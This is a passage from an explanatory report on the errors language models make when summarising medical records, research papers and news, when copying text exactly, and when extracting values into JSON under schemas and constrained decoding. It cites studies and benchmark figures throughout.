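AI summaries can contain about as many errors as summaries written by clinicians. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the human ones. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes, which contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

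Newer models seem to invent less, although the reported rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* covers a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of hospital stays for 11 physicians. In feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in only two. But an inaccuracy is also unsupported content, so at least 20 of the drafts contained a hallucination by this report's definition.

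One of the 11 AI errors on the simulated records was a false reason for a real dose increase. The summary attributed the increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. But the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the blood test that would show worsening had not yet been done.

### Research papers

Summaries of research papers often go wrong in a similar way, with familiar words making a different claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

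- A finding about a particular group becomes a *generic*, a statement about a whole category with no number or "some" attached. "Parental warmth is protective" is their example.
- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One abstract and its summary from the study show the change from past to present tense. The abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions" than avoiding caffeine. (These are early heartbeats that begin in the heart's upper chambers.) ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase the occurrence of premature atrial contractions".

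Nearly every word of the summary has a match in the abstract, but the summary turns what happened to the participants in one trial into a general claim about what coffee does. It also omits the comparison with avoiding caffeine and the word "daily". The meaning of "significantly" changes too. In the abstract it is a statistical term, and a trial can be too small to find a significant difference. In a general statement about coffee, most readers would take the word to mean "by much".

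A trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. When Llama 3.3 70B summarised the trial's conclusion, it called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The model left out the dose, the time limit and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a claim about safety that was not in the conclusion.

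### What happened when the prompt asked for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. One only asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table covers the four newer models that received all three prompts. It shows the share of their summaries of 100 medical abstracts that drew a broad conclusion when the abstract had not.

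| Model | Simple request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Twenty of the 100 abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so a model could broaden the conclusions of only the other 80. Given a simple request, Llama did so for 71 of them, or 89%.

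Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model that received the prompt except Claude. Across the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the simple request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is like people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they have not tested the idea. Another possible explanation is length, as with Vectara's rates. A single broad claim was enough to count against a summary, so longer summaries had more chances to include one, and the statistical analysis did not adjust for the number of claims.

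Experts drew broad conclusions less often than language models when summarising the same research. Peters and Chin-Yee had summaries of the 100 full articles from NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists summarise new research for other doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a summary containing one were 4.85 times as high for the models tested (versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the experts.

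Press reports turned the odds ratio of 4.85 into "five times more likely", which overstates the difference. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. If 20% of expert summaries had a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, which means 55% of the model summaries would have one, a little under three times as many.

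Broad conclusions can be correct. Scientists often generalise from samples, and the present tense is a normal way to report an established result. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether summaries were faithful to their sources, not whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is probably lower than the share that overgeneralised.

The effect of leaving out a finding's limits also depends on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. A specialist may fill in the missing limits from experience, but a patient can't tell that any are missing.

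### News

In December 2024, some BBC readers saw an iPhone notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who had been charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was alive and in custody. The line came from an Apple Intelligence feature that condenses multiple alerts from one app into a single summary. The summary also included items about Syria and South Korea (9to5Mac, *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*), both of which were correct according to Mediaite's *Apple Takes Heat Over False AI-Generated ‘News’ Alert*.

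Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that the feature had also shortened a New York Times headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested". The summary reported an authorised arrest as one that had happened, much as a scribe recorded an ordered ECG as done.

The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment at the time, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*. The error had appeared within 48 hours of the feature's British launch, and TechSpot reported that a journalism group wanted Apple to remove the feature. By 16 January 2025, Apple planned to disable the summaries for news apps, according to an update by Willison.

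These incidents don't show how often such errors happen, because nobody counted the correct summaries. The model was also unusually weak. Willison understood it to have about three billion parameters, small enough to run on the phone, so its mistakes are a poor guide to the mistakes large models make.

Two larger studies tested AI assistants on questions about the news. Most of their results depend on how well the assistants found and chose sources as well as how faithfully they reported them, but a check of quotations tested faithfulness directly. BBC journalists found that 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article, as Nieman Lab reported in early 2025. The journalists also found that Google's Gemini misstated the National Health Service's advice on vaping.

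The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC later that year. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, but it does not count altered quotations separately in that figure. EBU (2025) found some improvement on the BBC's earlier results, though error levels were still high.

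### Who is in a position to notice?

| Summary of | Typical error | Likely harm | Best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultation or hospital stay | Missing fact, or an invented detail in a gap | Wrong treatment for one patient | The clinician who was there |
| A research paper | Claim broader than the finding | Poor treatment or policy decisions affecting many people | A reader who opens the paper and understands its limits |
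| News | False event or altered quotation | False beliefs, and damage to the people and publishers named | The publisher, or a reader who opens the article |

Medical notes have the most dangerous errors, but also the person best placed to catch them, because the doctor who signs the note took part in the conversation. It is unclear how well doctors do this. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians made no changes to 15% of the 960 notes that had editing data, although some of those may have needed none. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. Neither figure measures how many errors the doctors caught. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes training for junior doctors who use scribes, finds that the published evidence does not measure this either. Once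 the doctor has signed, the next reader has only the note and will probably mistake an invented examination for a real one.

Nobody has a comparable duty to check a research summary. The paper is usually available, but a reader who searches it for the summary's key terms will find them all. To notice that anything has changed, the reader must know why a past tense or a named group matters. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until you realise it has changed the meaning.

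People quickly noticed the mistake in the Mangione alert because it concerned one of the most closely followed criminal cases of the month. A similar mistake about an obscure case might have reached only people who had no reason to doubt it, since it appeared under the name of a publisher they trusted. An altered quotation is easier to catch because anyone with the article can search it for the exact words.

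## Can a language model copy text exactly?

Reformatting should leave most of a document's words and numbers unchanged, so copying is a simple test of whether a model can reformat text. A copy-and-paste command always copies text exactly, but a language model has to generate the copy one token at a time, just as it generates a summary.

### Copying by matching

A language model can copy text by *matching*, which means finding where its last few output tokens occur in the source and writing the token that comes next there. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can copy long texts this way as long as no sequence of n tokens appears in them twice. They then trained a transformer to copy random strings and tested it on strings with a duplicated sequence. Duplicates of up to four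 tokens made little difference, but accuracy began to fall at five, which suggests that the model had learned to match on about its last five tokens.

Repeated sequences make the match ambiguous, which can cause the model to omit text or duplicate it. Suppose the source is `0 0 1 0 0 2` and the model matches on its last two digits. It starts by writing `0 0`, which occurs twice in the source, once before a 1 and once before a 2. If it picks the 2, it writes `0 0 2` and skips half the string. If it picks the 1 and continues to `0 0 1 0 0`, it faces the same choice again, and picking the 1 this time makes it repeat `1 0 0`. Matching on three digits would fix this example, because `1 0 0` occurs only once, but it would fail on a source with longer repeats.

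How often sequences repeat depends on how many different symbols the source uses. With two symbols, there are only 32 possible sequences of five, so a string of 37 symbols, which contains 33 such sequences, must repeat at least one. With 26 letters, there are nearly 12 million possible sequences of five, and by Jelassi and colleagues' formula, a random string of 300 letters has less than a 1% chance of repeating one.

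A model could avoid the problem by copying by position, looking up the 200th token of the source when it writes the 200th token of the copy. This works for any string, but it is awkward for a transformer. Most transformers represent how far apart two tokens are, and the distance from a source token to its copy grows with the length of the source, from about 50 tokens for a 50-token source to about 5,000 for a 5,000-token one.

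Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, proved that a transformer with one layer and the usual kinds of position information cannot copy every string of up to five symbols made from only two distinct symbols. Two layers are enough, and commercial models have many more, so they have the capacity to copy by position, but training may not have taught them to use it. In a small model that Wen and colleagues examined, some components tracked position and others matched recent tokens, and similar text nearby pulled the final step away from the right place.

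### Two symbols

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues asked five leading models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus) to copy strings made of only two symbols. They tested 50 strings in each of five length bands, from 128 to 4,095 symbols, well within the amount of text these models can read at once. All five models failed to copy a substantial share of the strings exactly. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%. A single wrong symbol counted as a failure, so these figures don't show how much of each copy was wrong.

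A second task was closer to everyday conversion. The models received 200 to 500 comma-separated readings from simulated physics experiments, such as a swinging pendulum, and had to return them as a Python list. The scoring compared only the numbers, ignoring brackets and spacing. The models often failed this task too. The readings repeated exactly every two to ten values, so each list was one short sequence repeated many times.

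To test whether repetition was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of four to ten letters to make a string of 1,000 letters, then changed some of them at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied the strings more accurately when more letters had been changed. Accuracy should have fallen if memory were the main difficulty, because random changes give a model more to remember. The result makes sense if the models match on recent tokens, because each change makes the letters around it easier to tell apart from the other repeats.

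Training on copying did not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, to copy strings made from two symbols, and it still failed. They also trained models of their own. One had 1.4 billion parameters and represented position with RoPE, as most current models do. After training on strings of up to about 1,000 symbols, it copied 99.6% of similar strings of that length, 26.8% at twice the length and none at four times. It copied only 21.6% of 1,000-symbol strings with a different pattern of repeats. Another version, which differed only in how it represented position, numbered tokens by line and by place within the line, so each source token had the same place number as its copy. It copied 92% of the 4,000-symbol strings. This is good evidence that, at least in small models, the way position is represented limits copying.

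### One letter, many times

A string of one repeated letter is the extreme case, because the next letter is always the same and the model only has to stop at the right length. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared such strings with random letters and with strings made of runs of one letter, averaging about 100 letters per run. It tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on lengths from 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 trials for each length and kind of string.

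The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but on long runs they often wrote too many letters or stopped too soon. When given a single letter repeated 300 times, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many letters, sometimes stopped early and sometimes returned nothing. Of its 112 empty answers across the whole test, 69 came from the 250 trials with a single repeated letter, 43 from the 250 trials with long runs, and none from the random strings.

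Tokens help to explain why stopping at the right point is hard. One of OpenAI's tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, splits a run of 300 letter b's into 75 "bbbb" tokens. The model's recent output looks the same after the 74th token as after the 75th, so the model can stop correctly only by keeping count. If the count is off by one token, the copy is four letters too long or too short.

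Guo and colleagues proved that some ways of representing position make it impossible for a model to copy a run of identical tokens beyond a certain length. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so after enough identical tokens, one more makes no difference to the model's calculation. If such a model writes the whole run correctly, it will then keep repeating the token instead of stopping. The proof does not cover RoPE, but small models that Guo and colleagues trained with RoPE also often failed. Near the longest length they had trained on, about 2,000 letters, these models copied 97% of random strings on average but only 26% of strings made of a single repeated letter. The 26% figure varied widely between training runs.

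The same thing happens with words. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber had models copy lists of 25 to 10,000 words that were all the same except for one, such as "apples" among hundreds of "apple". As the lists grew, models often repeated the common word until they reached their output limit, while others stopped short. Some also made extrinsic errors, writing words that were not in the source. Partway through a 10,000-word list of "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro began to write what looks like a web address about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California.

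Hong and colleagues work for Chroma, which sells a database for finding relevant passages. The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse* points out that the company benefits if models handle long inputs badly. But the later results from the two university teams support the same conclusion.

### Research papers, filler text and commit lists

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested copying with text closer to an ordinary document. Versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 70 billion parameters all perfectly copied passages from research papers published in April 2025, which were probably too recent to be in the models' training data.

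The models then made mistakes when copying paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler. Veitsman and colleagues lined up each copy with its source to find where the errors started. Nearly every error began at an ambiguous token, meaning one that is followed by different tokens in different parts of the source. This fits the matching account, but randomised filler probably contains many ambiguous tokens, so some of the pattern would appear even if errors began at random positions. Even a copy with only a few errors could contain long ones, and sometimes the model kept inserting text and never returned to its place in the source.

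Disabling the components that do the matching is a stronger test of the matching account. Induction heads, which are parts of a transformer, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve the token after it. When Veitsman and colleagues removed these heads from a model, it could no longer copy text forwards, but its ability to copy in reverse order hardly changed.

The models were also worse at reverse copying to begin with. In one test they received a history from Git, a program that tracks changes to software and gives each saved change a long identifier. The Llama models could list the identifiers in their original order almost perfectly, but were less accurate when they had to reverse it. The Qwen models could not do the task in either direction. Many conversions change the order of their contents, so results from copying in the original order may understate the risk.

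### Hundreds of long decimals

Programmers often ask models to put a list of values into code. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 11 open-weight models 100, 300 or 500 numbers, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and asking for Python code containing all of them. Of the 2,200 runs with 100 numbers, 41% were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers were.

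These results look like a collapse in copying ability, but the detailed scores suggest another cause. The table shows how many numbers each model copied in its best run:

| Model | Perfect runs with 100 numbers | Most copied from a list of 300 | Most copied from a list of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 269 | 271 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 265 | 259 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 144 | 135 |
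| Mistral Large 123B | 0% | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 236B | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Code Llama 34B | 0% | 238 | 54 |

Apart from Code Llama, each of these models stopped at nearly the same number whether the list had 300 entries or 500. The largest DeepSeek and Mistral models never got far past 60, which would also explain why they never completed a list of 100. Haque and colleagues suspected a limit on output length, which would produce this pattern, but did not have the output lengths to confirm it. The models' zeros are therefore weak evidence that they copied individual numbers badly.

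An output limit doesn't explain why, in 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 56.5% of those with 500, the output looked like code but contained none of the numbers. The model may have failed, or the software may have cut the prompt short before the model read it. Either way, the code may run without an error message even though most of the data is missing.

### The arithmetic of length

If a model copies each token correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that a copy of n tokens is perfect is pⁿ. Even very high accuracy per token leaves a substantial risk in a long document:

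| Accuracy per token | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.999% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

A 5,000-token document is roughly ten pages of English. A model has a 99% chance of copying it perfectly only if it averages no more than about one error per 500,000 tokens. The last column also roughly shows what happens when a model rewrites the same ten pages ten times.

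The calculation assumes that every token is equally risky, which the copying studies contradict. *Beyond Exponential Decay* makes this objection to the formula in general, arguing that errors cluster in a small number of key tokens. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, the chance of a perfect copy becomes:

P(perfect copy) = (1 − error rate of key tokens)ᵏ × (1 − error rate of other tokens)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a 5,000-token document has 50 ambiguous points, each with a 1% chance of error, and the model makes no errors elsewhere. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, the same as with 99.99% accuracy on every token. But a document of the same length with no ambiguous points would always be copied perfectly, and one with 500 would be copied perfectly less than 1% of the time. Average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular document will be copied perfectly. Length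 also matters less than the simple formula implies if extra text adds few ambiguous points. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues, the number of key tokens usually grows more slowly than the text.

A model's accuracy on each item can also fall as the text gets longer. In Haque and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b copied about 20,000 numbers without an error in its 100-number runs. At that accuracy, nearly all of its 300-number runs should have been perfect too, but none were. The cause may have been an output limit or the model losing its place, but either way, testing only short lists would not have revealed the problem.

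Errors can also cause further errors, because the model continues from its own output. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that in text generation these further errors accumulate more than the average error rate per step would predict. They don't change the chance of a perfect copy, since one wrong token already ruins an exact match, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes, but they do affect how bad a failed copy is. One failed copy may have a single wrong digit, while another may be missing three paragraphs because the model lost its place.

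### Numbers, links and unwanted corrections

Numbers carry extra risk because a tokeniser often splits one number into several tokens. If it groups digits in threes, the long decimal above takes 11 tokens, including one for the decimal point. At 99.99% accuracy per token, about one such number in 900 would contain an error. The error would also be hard to notice because a number with a wrong digit usually looks plausible, unlike a misspelled word.

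Haque and colleagues argue that random digits are hard to copy because the surrounding text gives no clue to the next digit. Jelassi and colleagues' tests of older, small models offer some support, as those models copied natural text better than the same words in random order. But the leading models of 2026 copied Guo and colleagues' random letters almost perfectly, even though the letters gave no such clues either. Repetition seems to be a bigger problem than randomness for these newer models.

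One changed character can make a link or identifier useless. *Towards Better Understanding of Cybercrime* (2024) found that Google Translate often altered web addresses in the messages it translated, while a general language model and a fine-tuned version of it left them unchanged. Language models can evidently copy links, but an error becomes more likely as the number of links grows. With 100 links of 30 tokens each and 99.99% accuracy per token, there is a 26% chance that at least one link will break.

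Training may also encourage a model to change text it should copy. Haque and colleagues suggest that models trained to give helpful, concise answers may shorten or reorganise a long list instead of writing it all out. They did not test this by comparing models before and after such training.

Models may also "correct" the source. When Hong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to copy a list that repeated the word "apple" but included one "apples", the model sometimes pointed out the discrepancy and asked whether to change it to match the rest. Asking lets the user refuse, so it is better than a silent correction like the change from "Kwikboil" to "Quickboil" in the kettle example.

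Recognising the word behind a misspelling is normally useful. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified parts of language models that help them understand misspelt input. The study did not test copying, but it shows that a model can represent the correct word internally while the source contains the misspelt one. A similar conflict may arise when the source contradicts a fact the model has learned.

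### What the tests mean for ordinary documents

The failure rates on two-symbol strings should not be applied to ordinary prose such as letters and reports. Wen and colleagues designed their strings to repeat, and hardly any prose consists of two words in varying order. A sequence of a few words in ordinary prose usually occurs in only one place. The perfect copies of research papers and the nearly perfect copies of random letters suggest that a capable model can usually copy a few pages of prose without an error. The evidence does not support a stronger claim, because only Jelassi and colleagues and Veitsman and colleagues tested copying of ordinary prose, and the models they used are now old.

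The tests are a better guide to documents that contain long repeats. A contract may use the same clause in several schedules with one date changed. A table may have dozens of rows that read "0, 0, 0, Yes", and a sensor may record the same temperature all night. A web page's code repeats the same tags around every item in a list. After copying a repeated passage, the model may have several possible places to continue from. If it picks the wrong one, it may skip or duplicate a row, or put one schedule's date in another, and the text will still look normal.

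The artificial tests probably exaggerate the risk. Real tables usually have something distinctive in each row, such as a name or reference number, which helps the model keep its place. Most tests of leading models also used little or no reasoning, so they don't show how well the same models would do if they numbered the rows first or used a program to copy them. Counting the errors in copies of real contracts, spreadsheets and sensor records would give a more useful estimate, but none of these studies did this.

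## What goes wrong when a web page or document is turned into JSON?

Extraction involves more choices than copying. For each field, the model has to find the relevant passage, pick the right value from any similar ones nearby, convert it to the required type and recognise when the source gives no value. The faulty kettle record in the first section, for example, gave the old price as the current one.

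In a typical extraction system, a program cleans the web page or converts the PDF to text, then sends the text to the model with an instruction and a schema. The model writes the record one token at a time, and a parser checks that the result is valid JSON and matches the schema. Cleaning the page can lead to a hallucination. If the program keeps only the visible text, it discards the addresses of links, which HTML stores in attributes. A model that has to fill in a link then has no address to copy, and the parser may accept any string the model writes.

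### How constrained decoding works

*Constrained decoding* prevents format errors by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the required format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into a set of states, such as "at the start of the price", and lists the tokens that may come next in each state.
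2. At each step, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software sets the score of every token missing from the current list to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens and moves to the next state.

If p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the new probability is:

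q(t) = p(t) / Z if t is permitted, and 0 if it is not

Suppose the model is about to write the kettle's price in a field that must hold a number. These probabilities are invented for illustration:

| Next token | Before masking | Permitted? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `34` | 60% | Yes | 86% |
| `"£` | 30% | No | 0% |
| `49` | 8% | Yes | 11% |
| Other numbers | 2% | Yes | 3% |

Masking stops the model from writing the price as text. But dividing by Z scales the probability of every permitted token equally, so "34" remains 7.5 times as likely as "49". The mask depends only on the schema and the output so far, so it cannot make the right price more likely relative to the wrong one.

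In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that matched the schema from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100% for all five small models tested. It fixed missing fields and numbers written as strings, but not failures to follow the meaning of an instruction.

The mask could occasionally create a wrong value. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" in a number field. The mask blocks the comma, the model continues with another digit, and the result is 890000, which is valid but ten times too large.

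### A required field with nothing to put in it

Now suppose that the schema for the kettle requires a weight, which the page does not give:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": {"type": "string"},
    "price_gbp": {"type": "number"},
    "weight_kg": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["name", "price_gbp", "weight_kg"]
}
```

JSON Schema does not treat null as a number, so the software blocks it. If the model gave null a probability of 90%, "1" 5%, "0" 3% and "2" 2%, blocking null would raise the other three to 50%, 30% and 20%. The record would then contain a plausible weight, with no sign that the model had given null a probability of 90%.

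A field's name also makes the model more likely to fill it in. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the model writes each field's name before its value, so the name influences what follows. Once the output contains `"weight_kg":`, a number is the natural continuation.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, isolated this effect by asking 13 models about information that was not there. In one test, a social media post came with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and the models had to describe the reaction. They answered in prose, in JSON that offered "insufficient evidence" or null for each field, or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often they invented a reaction:

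| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to decline | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 gives the clearest evidence that a form can cause a model to invent content. In prose, it almost always said that there were no replies to describe, but it filled in the required fields every time. Haiku and Opus did better with required fields mainly because they broke the format and refused, Haiku in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. A program expecting JSON would treat those refusals as failures.

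The test behind the 100% figures measures whether a model will break the required format to avoid inventing something, because the schema gives it no way to decline and any answer that fits is an invention. Most of the open-weight models also invented reactions when writing prose, so the format cannot be the main cause of their errors. Usman, an independent researcher, built artificial examples for the test. Describing a crowd's mood also leaves more room for inference than extracting a weight.

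A second test used customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment in all 20 trials when it had to choose from a fixed list, but it never invented a customer quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A number field, like the one for the kettle's weight, can't hold such a note. All three Claude models invented nothing about these customers, including Sonnet, which had usually invented a crowd's reaction. How a model fills in one kind of form therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will fill in another.

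The option to decline did not help every model. Usman also ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding that permitted "insufficient evidence" or null. In 200 trials, the models used these options 12 times, always in a field about the level of controversy and never in the three fields that described the reaction. When the fields were required, an instruction not to infer sentiment also had no effect on four of six models, though each was tested only ten times.

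Some benchmarks require models to fill in values they cannot find. In *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, the prompt instructs a model that cannot extract a required field to give the first option if the field has a fixed list of options and the schema has no default value. If a shop's list of colours began with "black", a product with no stated colour would be recorded as black, and a reader who didn't know the rule would take that as a fact.

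### Lists that must have a minimum length

A schema can also require a minimum number of items in a list. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. They focused on documents with fewer true items than the schema's minimum of three or five.

Without a minimum number of items, 34.5% of the lists were too long. Showing a minimum in the prompt raised this to 55.4%, and enforcing it with constrained decoding raised it to 90.1%. An enforced minimum leaves almost no way to return a short list, but 51.0% of lists were still too long when the models could write "N/A" in the spare places. A minimum did not lengthen the lists for documents that already had enough items, which is good evidence that the spare places caused the padding.

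In one example, an email contained a single request, for an estimate of how someone's time was divided. The schema required at least three, so Qwen3.5-9B listed the real one and added two pieces of text from the email that were not requests: a sentence explaining that the estimate would be a guess, and "Thanks, Alan".

When the models were given a minimum number of entries but the software did not enforce it, about 63% of the entries added as padding were real text of the wrong kind and roughly a quarter were invented. Nearly half of all the extra entries would have passed a check for whether they appeared in the source.

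Two earlier audits that Barali and Paudel cite found a similar pattern without a minimum length. In one, text absent from the input made up at most 4.3% of GPT-4's errors. In the other, only 1.2% of wrongly extracted items had no support in the source, while about 66% were real names or terms from the wrong context. Models can invent values when there is nothing suitable to copy, as they did in Usman's tests, but when a document contains plausible alternatives, they seem to copy the wrong one more often than they invent one.

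Automatic retries, in which a program sends an invalid record back to the model with the error message, can make padding worse. When Barali and Paudel did this with Qwen3.5-9B's short lists, the share that were too long rose from 10% to 69%. The error message repeated the minimum, which pushed the model to add items even when the short list was correct.

Of 9,542 public schemas, 7.7% required at least one item in some list of strings or objects, but only 0.3% required two or more. Even a minimum of one made the models more likely to return items when a document had nothing to list. They returned at least one item from such documents 34.9% of the time without a minimum, 42.3% when they saw the minimum and 82.4% when the software enforced it.

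### How many values are right?

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on extraction from three kinds of source: Wikipedia passages, scanned or complex PDF pages, and recorded meetings. The models received everything as text, with transcripts in place of images and audio, so the test did not depend on their ability to see or hear. *Value accuracy* is the share of fields whose content is correct, and here it required an exact match with the answer key. These are the results for the best model on each source:

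| Source | Records | Best model | Outputs that matched the schema | Value accuracy | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97% | 83% | 88% |
| Images | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67% | 84% |
| Audio | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 46% |

The gap between valid format and correct content is clear, but subtracting value accuracy from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because values can score zero for other reasons. One model made a real error, giving a product's target age group as "25 to 35" when the meeting had settled on 15 to 35. Another wrote "First of December" instead of "December 1st" and also scored zero for that field. The right items in the wrong order scored zero too, as did every value in an output that failed the format check.

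The best image model scores 17 points higher on partial credit, which rewards shared words, than on value accuracy. This gap suggests how much wording matters. Answers about meetings can also be worded in more ways than a name or nationality can. Length may make the task harder too, since the meeting transcripts averaged about 7,400 tokens and the Wikipedia passages about 900. But length cannot explain the lower scores on images, whose transcripts averaged only about 530 tokens.

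Enforcing the schema made little difference to how accurate the values were. On the meeting transcripts, it changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for the three models that Singh and colleagues tested with and without enforcement.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, compared a schema in the prompt with the same schema in the prompt and enforced. They gave 22 models 995 synthetic emails, such as requests for sick leave or IT support. The totals across all models were:

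| | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Outputs that failed | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated failed outputs and more than halved the number of missing items, but wrong values and extra fields rose by 46%. Part of this rise comes from how errors are counted. A failed output has no values to mark as wrong, but once the software turns it into valid JSON, its mistakes are included in the total.

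Enforcement cut the number of completely correct outputs from the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 433 to 364. Counting does not explain this drop, because only one output had failed without enforcement. Strict formats may leave no room for intermediate steps, a concern that *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises about small models, which may need to write down partial results before answering. But GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not write out reasoning by default, also produced more faulty outputs with enforcement, 555 instead of 473. Both models are older. Their results, together with those of Singh and colleagues, suggest that the effect of enforcement on values varies from model to model.

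### Finding records on a web page

Web pages often contain many similar records, such as the products in a search result. *NEXT-EVAL* (Kim, Kim and Jeong, 2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could find the parts of a page that belong to each record, using 164 real pages with more than 12,000 records in total. The model had to answer with XPaths, the addresses of elements in a page's tree. On the kettle page, for example, `/html/body/ul/li[2]` is the address of the second list item, which holds the dispatch time.

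The model received each page in one of three forms. Slimmed HTML keeps the tags but removes their attributes. Nested JSON represents the same tree with objects inside objects. A flat list pairs every path with its text, so the kettle page becomes:

```json
{
  "/html/body/h1": "Tarnbeck Kwikboil Kettle",
  "/html/body/p": "Now £34.99 (was £49.99)",
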